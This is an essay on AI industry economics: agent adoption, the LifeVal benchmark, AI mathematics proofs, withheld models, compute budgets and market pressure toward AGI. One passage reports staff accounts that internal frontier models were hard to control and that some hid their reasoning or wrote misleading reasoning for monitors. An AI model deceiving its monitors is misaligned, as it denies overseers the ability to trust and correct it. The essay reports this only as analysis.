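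Download figures are even harder to interpret. Muse averaged about 510,000 downloads a day in the 30 days before the December report, almost twice its rate in the first month. But around 70% of these came from outside the US, which leaves about 153,000 a day for the US, down roughly 40% from about 255,000 in the first 40 days. The growth therefore came from new countries. The reach of more than 700 million users in the 金融界 headline is Morgan Stanley's estimate of the number of people with internet access in the eight countries where Muse is available, and most of them have never used it.

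### What people delegate

Zuckerberg says shopping is the most common use of Muse. Osmonbekov gives the average purchase as over $200, while Сизов attributes that average to just over a quarter of the engaged users who bought something. Either way, some people trusted Muse with more than small purchases. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because people spent more than either company expected. Users also connected Muse to their email and calendars.

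These purchases are stronger evidence than sign-ups because a mistake would cost the user money. But they don't show how much of the work Muse did. A user might ask an agent to choose the best headphones under $250, or might already have chosen a pair and only ask the agent to order it.

Meta also has a reason to encourage shopping. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American. If Meta charged shops a 3% fee, it would earn $6 on a $200 purchase and would need 50 such purchases a year from a user to earn $300. Zuckerberg's forecast therefore depends on people buying a large share of what they need through Muse, on higher fees or on other sources of income.

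In OpenAI's *LifeVal* study, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of Americans to imagine a digital assistant that knew their preferences and never made mistakes. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents gave the most they would have paid for its help throughout 2025. The researchers estimated that Americans would pay $1.7 trillion a year in all. Household tasks such as managing money and arranging repairs accounted for $505 billion and caring for others for $329 billion, but shopping for only $81 billion.

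The averages add up to about $6,360 per person per year, or 26 times the price of ChatGPT Plus, which is far too high to be a sales forecast. Respondents valued each activity separately, so nobody had to fit the total into a budget, and real agents do make mistakes. The researchers excluded more than half of the 3,837 respondents for failing at least one attention or comprehension check. The ranking of activities is more useful than the total. Shopping makes up less than 5% of the estimated value yet is Muse's leading use, perhaps because it is easier to hand over than family finances and because Meta built Muse to do it.

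### Whether errands need the strongest model

OpenAI turned the survey into a test, also called LifeVal, with 169 tasks such as finding childcare or completing a benefits application. Each task comes with personal files and a person's past ChatGPT conversations, and a grader checks what the model did. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that OpenAI says it used the test to track its models over the previous year and decide what to improve. This is direct evidence that ordinary people's needs, or OpenAI's estimate of them, influence how OpenAI trains its models.

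| Model | Release | LifeVal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

The best model of late 2025 was much worse at errands than its successors, so everyday demand can reward progress at the frontier. But the gains then almost stopped. Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 in mathematics but hardly better on LifeVal. At the highest reasoning setting, the two scored about the same. At list prices, an attempt at that setting cost an estimated $20.04 on Astra, about as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus, and $9.65 on GPT-5.6.

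These scores are averages that may include partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model completes four errands in five. They may also understate Astra's abilities. Yang and colleagues found that Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't verify something, which they associate with better alignment. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

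Many of the remaining failures have little to do with hard reasoning. Models often missed facts in the user's old conversations. They met only a third of the grading criteria that depended on those conversations, compared with 56% of those that depended on personal details supplied with the task. Ordinary users may therefore gain more from an agent that remembers details such as a daughter's allergy than from one that is better at hard reasoning.

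OpenAI's choices suggest that it came to a similar view. In November it began sending some Dots tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model than Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI later said GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. If that ratio applied to the $20 errand, a Plus subscription would cover seven such errands a month at list prices. Dots reached a wider public when cheaper models became good enough to run them.

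### Gemini inside Google Search

Google brings its models to people who never chose an AI assistant. Its AI Overviews, written by Gemini, appear above the usual links for many searches. Google said in July 2025 that they had more than two billion monthly users. That November, it added Gemini 3 to AI Mode, a conversational form of search, on the day it released the model, starting with US subscribers to its paid AI plans. Google said it would soon send the hardest searches to Gemini 3 and leave simpler ones to faster models.

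AI Overviews' two billion users are many times Muse's audience, but that figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search. It may include people who scroll past an AI Overview to reach a link, whereas Muse's users at least chose to install it. The figure also doesn't show how often people saw an answer from a strong model, or whether they could tell when they did.

Google also has a defensive reason to do this. According to Forlini, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles one-fifth as many searches as Google. The figure depends on which questions OpenAI counts as searches, but even half that number would threaten Google's main business. Mass demand clearly influences where Google puts its models. But people who want a quick answer dislike waiting, which gives Google a reason to use its strongest model sparingly.

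### Whether people asked for agents

Companies have promoted agents heavily. Muse took an estimated 39% of Meta's advertising spending in early October, up from 23% in September, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI gave the dot its own tab in the ChatGPT mobile app for Pro users in November, and Dots are on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Advertising and prominent placement can easily explain why people try an agent, but they explain less well why 37% of new users remain after two weeks, or why some let Muse spend their money.

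The order of events also suggests that companies acted before they knew what the public wanted. SpaceX introduced Grok Bot in August, before Muse came out, although Forlini writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step. OpenAI could hardly have built Dots in the three weeks after Muse's launch, and it was already planning shopping agents in 2025. The companies were betting that better models would create demand.

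So far, the bet looks better for Muse than skeptics might have expected. Its retention suggests that some people do want an agent to run their errands, though the evidence covers only a small part of the public over three months. LifeVal suggests that these people need a model well beyond the best of late 2025 but gain little from paying for the strongest one. Their demand gives labs a reason to make agents cheaper, more reliable and better at remembering their owners, but much less reason to fund the next advance in mathematics.

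## Mathematical proofs and unreleased models

GPT-6 Astra's large lead in mathematics made it hardly any better at errands, and mathematical calculation makes up only about 3% of ChatGPT messages. Yet OpenAI worked hard on famous mathematical problems in 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have models that no customer can buy. Neither the proofs nor the unsold models bring in revenue directly, so they are good cases for studying motives other than sales.

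### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing has about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbors one unit away and each pair uses two points.

A longer distance in the same grid works better. The number 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Erdős took this further with numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways, which gives about this many pairs, where *C* is a constant:

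*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

As *n* grows, the fraction slowly shrinks toward zero. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limit, so that no fixed exponent above 1 could hold for ever larger *n*.

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. It replaces Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more unit distances. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. No customers were waiting to buy this result, and the extra factor is tiny at any practical size, since *n*^0.014 is only about 25 when *n* is a one followed by 100 zeros.

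OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, though the paper lists OpenAI as its only author. Outside mathematicians also checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

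OpenAI won praise from Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He called the proof "a milestone in AI mathematics". Several of the experts OpenAI consulted, however, thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, acknowledged that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

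### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that an exact mathematical theory underlay their approximations. On October 26, OpenAI announced such a proof for the four dimensions of space and time. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that an internal model produced it. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

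OpenAI handled this result differently from the Erdős proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which also covers results in harmonic analysis and computer science, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organize groups to work out what the results meant. Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the group on Yang–Mills theory.

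OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer can confirm that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but people still have to decide whether that theorem matches the announcement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

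OpenAI's announcement included a more ambitious claim about the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a critic who calls the release a "publicity stunt". The critic objects that the construction contains no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model, and so has nothing to do with that theory. The objection doesn't affect the Yang–Mills proof, but if it is right, OpenAI overstated the importance of part of its work.

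Some customers have access to abilities similar to those behind the proof, though the proof itself is not a product. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes turning an idea into a detailed proof with Astra, which is available to anyone who buys the right plan. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, so his experience is weak evidence of how many physicists would pay for such help.

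### Why OpenAI works on famous problems

OpenAI said in May that its purpose was to test reasoning. Mathematics suits this purpose because its questions are precise and one bad step can ruin a long argument. OpenAI also needed harder tests, since Astra later scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath. In February the company had run an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by outside experts (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). A fixed set of problems is a better test than a single famous success because the failures count too.

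However, OpenAI held a press call in September, which a test alone would not require. It announced that a model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. This was another Millennium Prize problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof was narrower than the announcement had suggested. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize.

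The prize would probably not have covered the cost anyway. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents over 88 hours, which likely cost millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If every agent ran the whole time and wrote 100,000 tokens an hour, the tokens would cost $4.4 million at Astra's list price. OpenAI takes in about that much every hour, so this is a cheap way to get worldwide attention, leaving aside the cost of developing the model.

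Attention can help a lab recruit. In the summer of 2026, one mathematician left academia for OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal. Few companies can hire such people with money alone, and many researchers want to work where the most impressive results are coming from. But OpenAI's handling of credit could deter them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about the role of outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on discoveries they haven't published. A company mainly trying to sell to scientists would have good reason to avoid that dispute.

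Investors may also have been part of the intended audience, since a famous proof is easier to explain than a benchmark score. OpenAI was seeking new funding at the time, but this is weak evidence of that motive because the company has been raising money for most of its existence.

There is better evidence that OpenAI saw mathematics as a step toward automating research. In its May announcement, OpenAI placed the Erdős result on a "longer-term path toward more automated research" and singled out AI research as the most important kind. It had already set public deadlines for this goal in October 2025, so it did not invent the motive to explain the proof. But success in mathematics is an imperfect guide to success in AI research, because a computer can check a finished proof, while testing an idea for training a better model may take days of experiments on scarce chips.

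Testing and automated research therefore best explain why OpenAI gave its models hard mathematics. Prestige better explains why it chose problems that newspapers would cover and announced the results so quickly.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists objected to the companies' approach. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls the push to solve them as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

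The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those ideas, connecting them to earlier work and teaching them to students. A company that wants only the answer can skip most of this work and leave it to others. It can announce a result before anyone has isolated the method or credited earlier contributors.

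Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians have changed their standards of proof and understanding before, for example when they accepted computer-assisted proofs. He adds that interpreting an AI's proof may take many people, as some human proofs already do.

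Nguyen may be right that mathematics will adapt, but that doesn't show the companies choose problems to suit mathematicians. By mid-September more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, so many of the people closest to the work did not want it in this form. Mathematicians had voiced similar worries earlier. In June, Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity was helping to distort people's picture of what mathematics is for.

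OpenAI responded to some of the criticism, saying that feedback from academics had shaped its October release. It did not change its position on authorship, arguing in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. Mathematicians influenced how OpenAI released its results, but the company kept solving famous problems.

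### Models kept from general sale

OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its best model on sale at the time. Anthropic also has internal models stronger than the ones it sells. One of its mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

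An unreleased model may be unfinished. Companies test every model and prepare it for customers before release, so a gap of a few weeks shows nothing about strategy. A decision to keep a finished model from most customers is more informative.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work but did not put it on general sale, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

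By November the debate had moved beyond a single model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, and researchers reported that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

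OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

Safety is not the only possible reason to keep a model off the market. A very large model might use so many chips per answer that selling it would crowd out other customers. It could also help competitors, who might train cheaper models on its answers. One way to separate these reasons is to look at what else the company does:

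| Main reason for holding a model back | What the company would probably do |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | Limit its own staff's use too, and release the model once safeguards work |
| Cost | Sell a little access at a very high price, then a cheaper version |
| Competition | Use the model freely inside, and refuse rivals at any price |

Cost alone is unlikely to keep a finished model off the market for long. OpenAI already sells a $500-a-month plan, and Anthropic has customers that spend more than $1 billion a year. Some customers would probably pay a lot for early access to a better model. Anthropic's delay to training is more consistent with safety concerns than with competition, because it also held up a model that its own researchers could have used.

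The competitive reason applies more strongly to research methods than to finished models. According to Epoch AI, a developer that learns what worked at a leading lab could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost by skipping most of the failed experiments. A lab can keep those findings secret and still sell the model.

Mills also reports that some people favor keeping the strongest models inside the labs and selling access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would limit misuse and make the models harder for rivals to copy, so a company could choose it for either reason.

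The employees told Mills they feared that executives might choose profits over safety. Most of them evidently expected commercial pressure to favor release, which suggests that in late 2026 the labs could still earn more by selling a strong model than by keeping it to themselves.

### How OpenAI divides its computation

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term research still took most of the company's computation in February 2026. Outside estimates provide a rough check on his statement.

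In its newest full breakdown, which covers 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI also says in a summary of its work that these experiments took most of the company's computation. Total spending on computation must therefore have been under $9 billion, which leaves less than $4 billion for serving users.

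Two other estimates give a rough figure for 2025. Epoch AI put projected research and development computation at about $9 billion. It later reported that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025.

| Year | Research and development | All computation | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
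| 2024 | About $5 billion | Under $9 billion | Over 55% |
| 2025 | About $9 billion, projected | About $17 billion | About 53% |
| 2026 | Unknown | About $50 billion, committed | Unknown |

An error of 10% in either estimate could push the 2025 share below half. Chen's claim still looks bold, because research and development includes work on the next version of ChatGPT as well as long-term projects. If the whole category took 53% of computation, about 94% of that share would have to count as long-term, foundational research for the claim to hold. OpenAI may have shifted chips toward research by February, or Chen may have defined such research very broadly.

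The research-led explanation predicts a large research share, but a company that cares only about sales would also spend heavily on research if customers left whenever a rival had a better model. OpenAI would have to spend more than $25 billion on research in 2026 for it to remain the majority, which is over two-thirds of the $35 billion in revenue it forecast for the year.

Anthropic's totals are more recent but less detailed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling. The total isn't split between research and serving customers, so it doesn't show which is driving the growth.

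### How a lab becomes its own customer

A lab can also use its models to make its own research faster. In that case it needs no outside buyer to profit from a better model, although it gives up the revenue that the same chips could have earned. Internal use makes financial sense when:

(value of the extra research) > (revenue from selling the same computation)

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and could earn $1 billion by selling the computation that its internal agents use. If the agents make the research 15% more productive, they are worth $1.5 billion, and the lab should keep running them. At 5%, they are worth $500 million, and the lab should sell the computation.

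In March 2026, OpenAI called a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its first target, an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

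OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of their use, at the prices outside developers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's staff also don't pay for their tokens, so they have less reason than a customer to stop when the results aren't worth the price.

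A lab's use of agents can grow much faster than its research speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to writing code and 60 to running experiments. If agents make the coding four times as fast, it takes 10 days and the whole project takes 70, so the lab can complete about 43% more projects a year. Even if the coding took no time, each project would take 60 days. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from its figures for agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

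Faster coding also makes the shortage of chips worse. A lab that completes 43% more projects needs 43% more computation for its experiments, on top of what the agents use. Automated research could therefore take chips from both ChatGPT users and paying businesses, at least until it produces ways to run the models with less computation.

OpenAI's leaders have mixed feelings about going faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company described its progress. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone, so the proposal is only modest evidence that it would give up an advantage.

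### Evidence that internal use matters more than sales

Better research can lead to better products, so heavy use of agents inside a lab doesn't by itself show that research matters more than sales. Stronger evidence would be a lab repeatedly turning away profitable customers to keep chips for its own agents. Anthropic has said it can't supply all the computation its customers want, but it hasn't published how much its internal agents use.

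AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how AI might develop, projects that a leading lab will come to use about 20% of its computation to serve outside users. Experiments would take 35%, artificial training data 20%, and the lab's own AI researchers between 5% and 10%, with most of the rest going to training. Outsiders can compare these projections with future accounts of how labs divide their computation. If a lab's outside share fell toward 20% while customers were still waiting for capacity, it would be hard to argue that the lab put current sales first.

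A lab might also keep a finished model for its own researchers after solving the safety problems and finding customers willing to pay more than the model cost to run. That would be strong evidence, because neither safety nor cost could explain the decision. Outsiders would probably need access to internal safety reviews to recognize such a case.

In OpenAI's latest instructions to staff, Brockman told them to put revenue first, nine months after the company called the automated researcher its North Star and 15 months before that project's deadline. This suggests that sales drive its product choices, although his exception for reasoning models fits either aim, since both customers and automated research need them. OpenAI hasn't yet had to choose between cutting products that make money and taking chips from the automated researcher. If it cuts the products and protects the chips, that would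 be evidence that research aims drive its choices.

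## Whether the market pushes toward general intelligence

Labs may be racing toward AGI because customers reward them for it, or because their founders and investors want it regardless of what customers think. If customers have little use for AGI, governments could restrict its development and customers would lose little. But if customers reward each step toward it, a lab that holds back alone will lose business to its rivals.

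### The argument that market pressure is weak

One argument is that existing models already answer most of ordinary users' questions well, so a more capable model would earn little more from them. On this view, market pressure toward AGI is weak, and the race to build it comes from the labs' own aims and their investors' hopes.

Message records support the premise that most questions are easy, since people mainly ask for everyday advice, information and help with wording. Epoch AI adds that the programming, science and mathematics benchmarks labs work hardest to improve seem quite unlike these requests. It suggests that the closest match is BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding information on the web, which gets less attention.

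However, the records contain only questions people thought worth asking, and users can't always tell whether an answer was good. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says the company was "shocked" by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and by the uses they found for it. A lab could reasonably expect stronger models to surprise it again.

OpenAI's claim of a capability overhang supports the next premise, that further capability earns little from ordinary users. If most people use only a fraction of what current models can do, a stronger model won't help them much until they learn to use the ones they have. In the same essay, OpenAI proposes closing the gap with better information, wider access and customizable tools, none of which requires a more capable model. Personal agents are the main counterexample, because they need a reliable model to run errands. But OpenAI's newest models have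 improved little on its own test of everyday tasks.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from ordinary users to the whole market. Businesses supply most of the leading labs' revenue, and a few big spenders supply most of that. A company that pays $1 million a year provides about as much revenue as 4,200 ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Labs could therefore have a strong commercial reason to improve their models even if most users were satisfied with the current ones.

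Competition can give labs a reason to invest in better models even when those models don't increase total spending. Suppose two labs share a market worth $100 billion a year, and either can spend $10 billion on research. If only one does, its better model wins 70% of the market. It then earns $60 billion after paying for the research, and its rival earns $30 billion. If neither invests, each earns $50 billion, and if both do, each earns $40 billion. Each lab is $10 billion better off investing whatever its rival does, although both earn more if neither invests than if both do. This pressure is strongest where buyers switch quickly, as they do in programming.

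Investors' hopes are also hard to separate from market pressure, because investors mostly hope for future sales. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI, but he thinks the commercial motive for building it is strong. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that companies want AGI because it could replace workers "one-for-one". Labor costs make up a large part of the world economy, which is about $100 trillion a year. He says AI companies believe that nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that an employer will pay that much to replace an employee.

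Anthropic's sales suggest that tools can earn more than this implies. Employers pay up to about $18,000 a year for each of the heaviest users of its programming agent. Those users still have their jobs, though their employers may have hired fewer other people because of the agent.

An employer can also save most of its labor costs without AGI. Suppose ten people do the same job and software learns to do 90% of it. One person could handle the remaining tasks for the whole team, and the employer would save nine of the ten salaries. If the remaining tasks require close knowledge of the rest of the work, the employer saves much less, and software that can do the whole job is worth far more. The reward for going from very useful AI to AGI therefore depends on how easily companies can divide up jobs.

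Aguirre also thinks that companies want power, including control over who gets AGI and how they use it. Companies would have that motive even if AGI turned out to be a poor business.

### The argument that the market rewards generality

The opposing argument is that the market rewards generality even if most users never need it. A lab earns extra revenue from its highest-spending customers, who pay for harder work, and it can serve them more cheaply with one general model than with many specialized ones.

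"Harder work" could mean deeper reasoning or a wider range of ordinary tasks. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect labs to profit more from agents that can browse the web, use office software and do standard white-collar tasks than from models that reason like Nobel laureates.

Their case rests on research being a small part of the economy. They estimate that private and public research added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, so research supplied only about a fifth of that growth. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company that develops a new technology usually captures only part of its value, which further reduces what it would pay for an AI researcher.

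These figures describe an economy without AI researchers, so they may understate what research could add once AI makes it cheap. Erdil and Barnett reply that research itself requires broad skills. They examined 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples or planning studies. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They classified the tasks themselves, and someone else might classify some differently.

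So far, though, the biggest buyers have paid largely for programming, so the market has rewarded depth in one well-paid skill at least as clearly as breadth.

The premise about cost is easier to state exactly. With *n* kinds of work to serve, one general model is cheaper to develop when:

(cost of the general model) + *n* × (cost of adapting it) < *n* × (cost of a specialized model)

Suppose a general model costs $5 billion to train and $10 million to adapt to each kind of work, while a specialized model costs $200 million to train from scratch. The general model is cheaper once a lab serves 27 kinds of work. For 100 kinds, it would cost $6 billion, compared with $20 billion for separate models.

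A large general model is also expensive to run, and a customer who needs only translation has no reason to pay for its other skills. Labs address this by training one large model and selling smaller, cheaper versions of it. The market may therefore reward labs for training a general model and then making specialized versions for customers to use.

Adapting a general model is inexpensive only if what it learned for one task helps with others. If each skill needs separate data and training, adapting the model could cost nearly as much as building a specialized one. The argument that the market pushes only weakly toward general intelligence also depends on how much skills transfer, because it holds only if research on hard problems does little to improve everyday advice.

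### Services, tools and agents

Demand for general skills may not create demand for a single AI system that pursues goals by itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses "AGI" for a self-improving agent with open-ended goals, and finds that the practical incentives to build one "appear surprisingly weak". Customers want services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service requires every skill, and AI can help develop new services as people need them.

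Drexler's argument is partly compatible with the case for generality. He treats "comprehensive" services as equivalent to "general" ones, and together such services would amount to AGI by the usual definition. But he questions whether customers need to buy one powerful agent instead of many limited systems.

Drexler thinks AGI agents are likely to arrive "unless actively prevented", even if incentives to build them are weak, because many people want to realize "the dream of AGI" and advanced services would make it easier to build. In that case, scientific curiosity and long-held ambitions would matter more than customers, as in the research-led explanation.

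The essayist Gwern took the opposite view of the market in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He compares tool AIs, which give people information to act on, with agent AIs, which act on their own. He concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", since people would rather be driven somewhere than be given directions.

Part of his reasoning is that people slow a fast system down. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to check the work. If AI does the other nine hours of work 30 times as fast, the job takes 1.3 hours, and the check takes up more than three-quarters of that. Removing the checker would cut the time to 18 minutes. The faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person, provided that the harm from mistakes doesn't outweigh the time saved.

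Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs, which only give information. A system that can choose what to study, how long to compute and which outside tools to use should learn and solve problems better than one that can't. An agent can also limit itself to giving information, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool AI. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and unusual situations could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

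The growth of programming agents since then supports Gwern's view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, likewise says that labs make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But Drexler's services can include agents with stable, limited jobs, and most agents on sale fit that description. People still make most of the planning decisions when they use Anthropic's programming agent. The market would clearly favor Gwern's view over Drexler's only if customers started paying for agents that choose their own tasks in pursuit of broad goals.

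In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI. They predict that working with AI and controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They also think AI will take a long time to transform the economy. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages: a lab creates a new language model, a company uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms then have to be persuaded to adopt the tool.

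In slides for a talk based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. If he is right, a lab short of revenue may gain more from improving its legal research tool than from training a stronger model, which weakens the pressure toward AGI in the short run. The normal-technology thesis is still compatible with strong pressure in the long run, since *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls only for treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

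AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI spreads slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Recent evidence partly supports each side. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Yet AI still accounts for a small share of US working hours, so a few heavy users could be adopting it quickly while most of the economy is not.

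### Whether skills rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Scores on tests of different skills can be correlated even if training in one skill doesn't improve another. Suppose three labs spend $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion on training. Each spends half on mathematics and half on errands, and each skill depends only on the money spent on it. The labs will rank in the same order on both tests, even though money spent on one skill is unavailable for the other. If the richest lab moved all its money to mathematics, its models would stop improving at errands.

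Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, skills are separate, but customers demand models with many of them and developers work on each one. Labs in that world would face what Epoch AI elsewhere calls "a real tradeoff" between pushing the frontier in particular fields and serving the most common uses.

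Researchers have tried to measure the common ability with factor analysis and a similar method, principal component analysis. They use both to look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models' scores. If one quantity accounted for all the differences, a model's result on one test would be enough to predict the rest. In human intelligence tests, the leading component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

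For AI models, the share is often higher. Epoch AI put it at about half, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The methods and tests differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether tests of paid work measure something different from academic tests. The study covered 12 benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks such as GDPval. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. This suggests that work skills and academic skills rise together.

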